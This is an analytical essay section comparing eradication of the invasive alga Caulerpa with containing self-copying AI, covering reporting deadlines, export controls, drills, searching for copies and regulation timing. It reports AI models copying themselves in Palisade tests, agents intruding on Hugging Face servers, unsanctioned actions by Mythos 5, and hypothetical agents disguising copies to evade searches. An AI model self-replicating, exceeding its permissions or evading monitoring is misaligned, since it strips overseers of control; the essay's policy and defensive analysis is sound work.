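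### Reporting deadlines and doubling times

Governments cannot help with incidents they have not heard about, so several now require AI developers to report them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, gives developers of the largest models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

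New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, developers there will have 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has happened or have reasonable grounds to believe so. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the European code sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when they become aware that their model was involved.

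The table illustrates how much a population grows before each deadline. The first growth column uses the alga's early rate at Monaco. The second assumes that copies of a program double every day. The third uses the 12-hour doubling time calculated earlier from the lowest success rate in Palisade Research's copying tests. Nobody has observed an AI system spreading at either of the last two rates outside a test.

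| Deadline | Where it applies | Alga, 4.5 months | Copies, 1 day | Copies, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | California and New York, imminent danger | 1.005 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 days | EU code, critical infrastructure | 1.01 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 72 hours | New York, other critical incidents | 1.02 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 5 days | EU code, cybersecurity breach | 1.03 times | 32 times | 1,024 times |
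| 10 days | EU code, death | 1.05 times | 1,024 times | About 1 million times |
| 15 days | California, other critical incidents; EU code, other serious harm | 1.08 times | About 33,000 times | About 1 billion times |

The figure of about 33,000 is 2^15, from one doubling a day for 15 days. The largest numbers show only what repeated doubling would produce, since a program that needs powerful GPUs would run out of machines before reaching them. But that limit would not help the authorities, because by then the report would describe a spread that was already over.

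By the same formula, responders must act within about 3.3 doubling times to keep growth below tenfold. That was 15 months for the alga at Monaco. It is a little over three days for AI copies that double daily, and 40 hours for those that double every 12 hours. The 17-day delay at Carlsbad was about an eighth of the alga's doubling time, equivalent to three hours for copies that double daily.

However, a company can disconnect its machines long before it has to report to a regulator, and has every reason to. Very short deadlines also produce thin reports, some of which will concern incidents that turn out to be trivial. The European code sensibly allows signatories to leave gaps in the first report if they record them. They must then update the report at least every four weeks and file a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

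The definition of an incident may matter more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, the theft or copying of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies to a loss of control. A model that quietly copied itself to a hundred servers without injuring anyone would therefore not qualify on either ground. It might qualify if it deceived its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's definitions are almost the same. In Europe, a model's removal of its own weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach even if no one is injured.

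California's reporting duty is also limited to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). The smaller Qwen model in Palisade's tests has 27 billion parameters, so it would have needed more than 600 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, and it almost certainly falls below it. For models below the threshold, California only encourages developers to report incidents. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller or less advanced models may pose serious risks later and may need further legislation. In any case, the developer of a downloadable model usually cannot know what somebody else's copy is doing.

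All these periods also start from discovery or awareness, so they leave out the time before detection. OpenAI's agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to them on 20 July. If the code's five-day period applied, it would have ended on 25 July, two weeks after the intrusion began.

### Borrowing an emergency power

California paid for the first treatment at Carlsbad partly by classifying the seaweed as if it were an oil spill. The nearest AI equivalent so far came on 12 June 2026, when the American government used export controls against Anthropic. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order suspended access to the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.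 The company said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) ties the ban to cybersecurity concerns, and no self-copying was at issue. The episode is still useful evidence because a government facing a fast-spreading program would probably use similar powers.

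The order supports applying the Caulerpa lessons to AI in one important way. It took two of the most advanced models in the world out of use at once, with no new legislation, whereas France had taken three and a half years to ban the sale of Caulerpa. Ending the order was also quick.

But export controls suited the problem badly, because they sort people by nationality and a cybersecurity risk does not depend on the user's nationality. American customers lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign ones. As written, the order also shut out foreign government testers. A month later, Mythos 5 carried out most of the unsanctioned actions in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. This suggests that officials were right to worry about the model but unwise to keep such testers away from it. The oil-spill classification had no comparable side effects, because it affected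 only the funding and permits for a local clean-up.

Export controls would be far weaker against copies that had already spread. They work on a company that hosts its models and obeys the law, but they would not affect a criminal running a downloaded Chinese model on hijacked servers. The existing powers of courts and police to seize servers or order companies to close accounts would be more useful. Officials could find out now how long it takes to get such an order at a weekend, instead of relying on someone to think of it in time, as someone did at Carlsbad.

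### Keeping skilled people on hand

Carlsbad had Woodfield, who suspected *Caulerpa* at once, and officials who had spent decades eradicating *Hydrilla*. Most people with equivalent experience of AI incidents work for the developers. Like the museum's divers, who knew the seabed at Monaco best, they know the systems best but have an employer with a reputation to protect. A government that depends entirely on them may learn about a problem late.

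Experience alone does not guarantee speed, since even SCCAT took about three months to begin removal at Newport in 2021. Software can spread faster than a team can wake up, read the alert and hold a meeting. At the faster of the two rates calculated earlier from the larger Qwen model's results, copies double every four hours, so their number quadruples during eight hours of sleep.

Automatic defences did better against the malicious package that Mythos 5 published. The software library's own security system removed it within about an hour, and although some systems had already run it, a committee would not have acted faster. Much of what skilled people can contribute against self-copying software is preparation, such as deciding beforehand which accounts a program may suspend without approval and which decisions must wait for a person.

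Anderson's "pest alarm" drill would suit preparation for self-copying AI. A cloud company, a developer and a government agency could imagine that stolen weights have appeared on a rented server, or that a worm is calling a commercial model through stolen accounts, and time their response. They would learn who can be reached on a weekend. The case for the drill rests more on its low cost than on results. A realistic exercise for software would cost more than one for a seaweed, but probably far less than one day of a major outage.

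Skilled people also need to know what to look for, as Woodfield did thanks to the publicity about the Mediterranean. Reports under SB 53 will reach far fewer people. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the reports are exempt from California's public records act, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. The office may pass reports to other agencies after weighing trade secrets and security. An administrator who reads about a new kind of worm a year late loses most of the benefit of the warning. Some secrecy is still reasonable, because a detailed account of a break-in can help the next attacker.

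The European code gives outsiders a larger part in detecting incidents. Signatories must make it easy for users and other third parties to report incidents, and must also watch the press, social media and research papers. In France, members of the public found nearly all the known colonies of the alga.

### Showing that every copy is gone

OpenAI overlooked one version of its research model when it shut down the model family after the Hugging Face intrusion. SCCAT assumed its divers would overlook some Caulerpa in the same way, and hid plastic plants to measure how often they missed them.

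A security team could do the same by planting harmless marked files or processes on its own network without telling the searchers where. The searchers would have an advantage over the divers, because exact copies of a file have the same digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents. A program can use that code to check thousands of machines overnight for very little money.

The weak point is coverage. Suppose an automatic search finds every copy on the machines it can reach, but reaches only 90% of a network. If ten copies remain, scattered at random, there is a 65% chance that at least one is on a machine outside the search. Repeating the search every night does not help, because it misses the same machines each time. Divers at Agua Hedionda had a milder version of this problem in the murkier parts of the lagoon. The first task is therefore to find out which machines exist,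 which large organisations often do not know.

Fingerprints are also fragile, because changing a single number among billions gives the file a new fingerprint and leaves the model working as before. Neither the alga nor SCCAT's plastic plants moved or disguised themselves, but an agent may do both, or its owner may do so for it. A detection rate measured with passive decoys would then be too high.

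SCCAT's rule of three clean years is also hard to apply to AI, because it relied on surviving plants growing. A copy of a model on an unplugged disk does not grow, but it can still run perfectly after ten years. A long quiet period after careful searches is good evidence that copies running and spreading inside a network with an owner are gone. No search could provide such evidence for weights that the public has downloaded, and eradicating them is not a realistic aim.

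### Where the seaweed is a poor guide

The alga took about eight years to spread from Monaco to Italy and Majorca, while Palisade's test chain passed through four countries in under three hours. European governments could have used those years to agree on a plan. With software, several countries may have the problem before any of them notices it, and a deadline that binds developers in California does not apply to a server in Helsinki.

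Nobody was trying to keep the alga alive. Boat owners spread it by accident, and most stopped willingly once they understood the danger. The colonies descended from the Monaco patch were clones and could not change their behaviour when they were covered with plastic sheets. A computer worm, by contrast, may have an author who watches the defenders and releases a new version when they find a remedy. It may also carry or call an AI model that looks for another way in by itself.

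Self-copying software has no seasonal slowdown. Cold slowed the alga every year, giving people in the Mediterranean a season when fragments seldom took hold. Much of the invasion later collapsed without human help. The number of machines running a worm may also fall, but that depends on owners repairing or replacing them.

Other differences favour the defenders. Every copy needs a machine with electricity, and usually an account that someone pays for. The owner can switch the machine off, which nobody can do to a seabed. A repair can also protect machines the worm has not reached, whereas no treatment ever made clean seabed immune to *Caulerpa*. *Root Cause*, a personal web page, points out that worms spread across the internet regularly until the 2010s, and predicts that people will use models with strong hacking skills to harden the same defences those models could break.

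That argument is sound, but a repair helps only after someone installs it, as the Slammer outbreak showed. Projects with one or two volunteers will probably be the slowest to benefit, as *The Next Ecology* suggests.

### Rules beforehand or correction afterwards

Much of the argument about AI regulation concerns timing. Some people want governments to set conditions, such as tests, safeguards or permission, before a company releases a powerful model. Others want companies to release models freely and governments to correct the harms that appear. Both sides can find support in the history of *Caulerpa*.

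Defenders of later correction can point to Carlsbad, where a quick, well-funded clean-up removed the alga even though no earlier rule had kept it out of California. They can add that regulators are bad at predicting which species or model will cause trouble. California's 2001 ban left out the species that later invaded Newport. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute similarly argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. On this view, the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which focus on published safety plans and incident reports, are about right for now.

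Advocates of prior rules can point to Monaco, where the alga could no longer be eradicated by the time anyone had good evidence of harm. A rule in the early 1980s that made aquariums filter their discharge would have cost little and might have prevented the whole invasion. The gap in California's ban supports a broader rule, which the state later adopted, as much as it supports having no rule. Correction also needs tools that somebody must require in advance. An analysis for the California Assembly noted that an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required developers only to disclose information about their ability to shut a model down. A previous bill, SB 1047, would have required them to keep that ability.

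Each side can cite the 1999 listing in its favor, because it did not keep the alga out but did help prepare for the response. Rules made in advance can therefore be worth having even when they prevent nothing, as long as they speed up the later correction.

The strongest argument against rules set in advance concerns false alarms. If only one warning in 20 is right, authorities who act on every warning will act needlessly 19 times for each time they needed to. If each response were an 18-day withdrawal like the one in June 2026, customers would lose nearly a year of service for each real threat. False alarms also damage credibility, as the talk of a "killer alga" showed in France. Permanent rules impose a similar but less visible burden, because every developer pays for the tests, including the many whose models would have done no harm.

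Missed alarms cost money too, and how to weigh them against false alarms depends on whether people can undo a mistake. A company that hosts its model can withdraw it in an afternoon, so fixing problems after release is often good enough, as long as someone is monitoring it. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so any protection has to come before release. Models released this way are the strongest case for prior rules.

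Prior rules are also hardest to enforce there. Catalonia banned the aquarium strain in 1992, while it was spreading freely along the neighbouring French coast. Similarly, an American or European rule on downloadable models would not bind a developer in China, where the Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests were made. The rule would still reduce the number of such models, but it would also withhold some useful ones from people who would have used them for defence.
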